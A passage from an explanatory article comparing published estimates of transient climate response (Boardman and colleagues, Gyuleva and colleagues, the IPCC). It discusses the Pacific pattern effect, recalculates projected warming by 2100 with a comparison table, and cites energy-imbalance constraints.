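*Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* raises a similar concern that natural variability can bias projections based on past warming. Boardman and colleagues acknowledge the pattern effect but reply that its size depends on the sea temperature dataset and that most research on it concerns ECS, not TCR. Gyuleva and colleagues add that Armour's analysis ended in 2014, before the recent surge, so the bias may now be smaller. Both replies are fair, but Boardman's range does not account for the effect, so its upper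 limit is probably too low.

How well past warming predicts future warming also depends on how the pattern of ocean warming changes. If the eastern Pacific catches up with the rest of the ocean, warming will be faster than the past trend suggests. If the cool pattern is a lasting response to greenhouse gases, the slower warming could continue for decades. A constraint based on past temperatures would then give a reasonable forecast, even if its estimate of TCR were wrong.

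### What the estimates imply for 2100

Boardman and colleagues also applied the method directly to future temperatures. Under SSP5-8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, their central estimate for the late twenty-first century is 4.3 °C above pre-industrial levels, compared with 4.4 °C in the IPCC's assessment. They conclude that the record years don't justify raising the projections and that limiting warming to 2 °C is still possible.

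Gyuleva told Aris that warming would be 25% higher for a given course of emissions, which is the ratio of 2.25 °C, the middle of her team's range, to the IPCC's 1.8 °C. The article then gives 3.25 °C by 2100 instead of the 2.6 °C that Climate Action Tracker expects if countries do what they have promised. That is exactly 2.6 × 1.25, so the calculation also increases the warming that has already happened. Human-induced warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, and a higher TCR affects only what follows:

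$$1.37 + 1.25 \times (2.6 - 1.37) \approx 2.9 \text{ °C}$$

The same calculation gives a rough comparison of the published ranges, assuming that 2.6 °C corresponds to a TCR of 1.8 °C.

| TCR estimate | Range of TCR, °C | Central warming by 2100, °C | Range of warming by 2100, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 | 1.2–2.4 | 2.6 | 2.2–3.0 |
| Boardman and colleagues | 1.28–2.33 | 2.6 | 2.2–3.0 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | 1.9–2.6 | 2.9 | 2.7–3.1 |

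These ranges leave out uncertainty about emissions and the carbon cycle. If natural variability or the ocean pattern has temporarily reduced past warming, the later catch-up would add to the projected warming. The lower limits differ by half a degree, compared with 0.3 °C for the central estimates. Under Gyuleva's range, a low climate sensitivity is unlikely to keep warming close to 2 °C on this emissions path.

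Douville and Allan (2026), in *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance*, combined surface temperatures with satellite measurements of the Earth's total energy imbalance. They found that the rate at which the Earth gains heat is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s, even with low emissions. That is more than ten years later than in the raw model projections.
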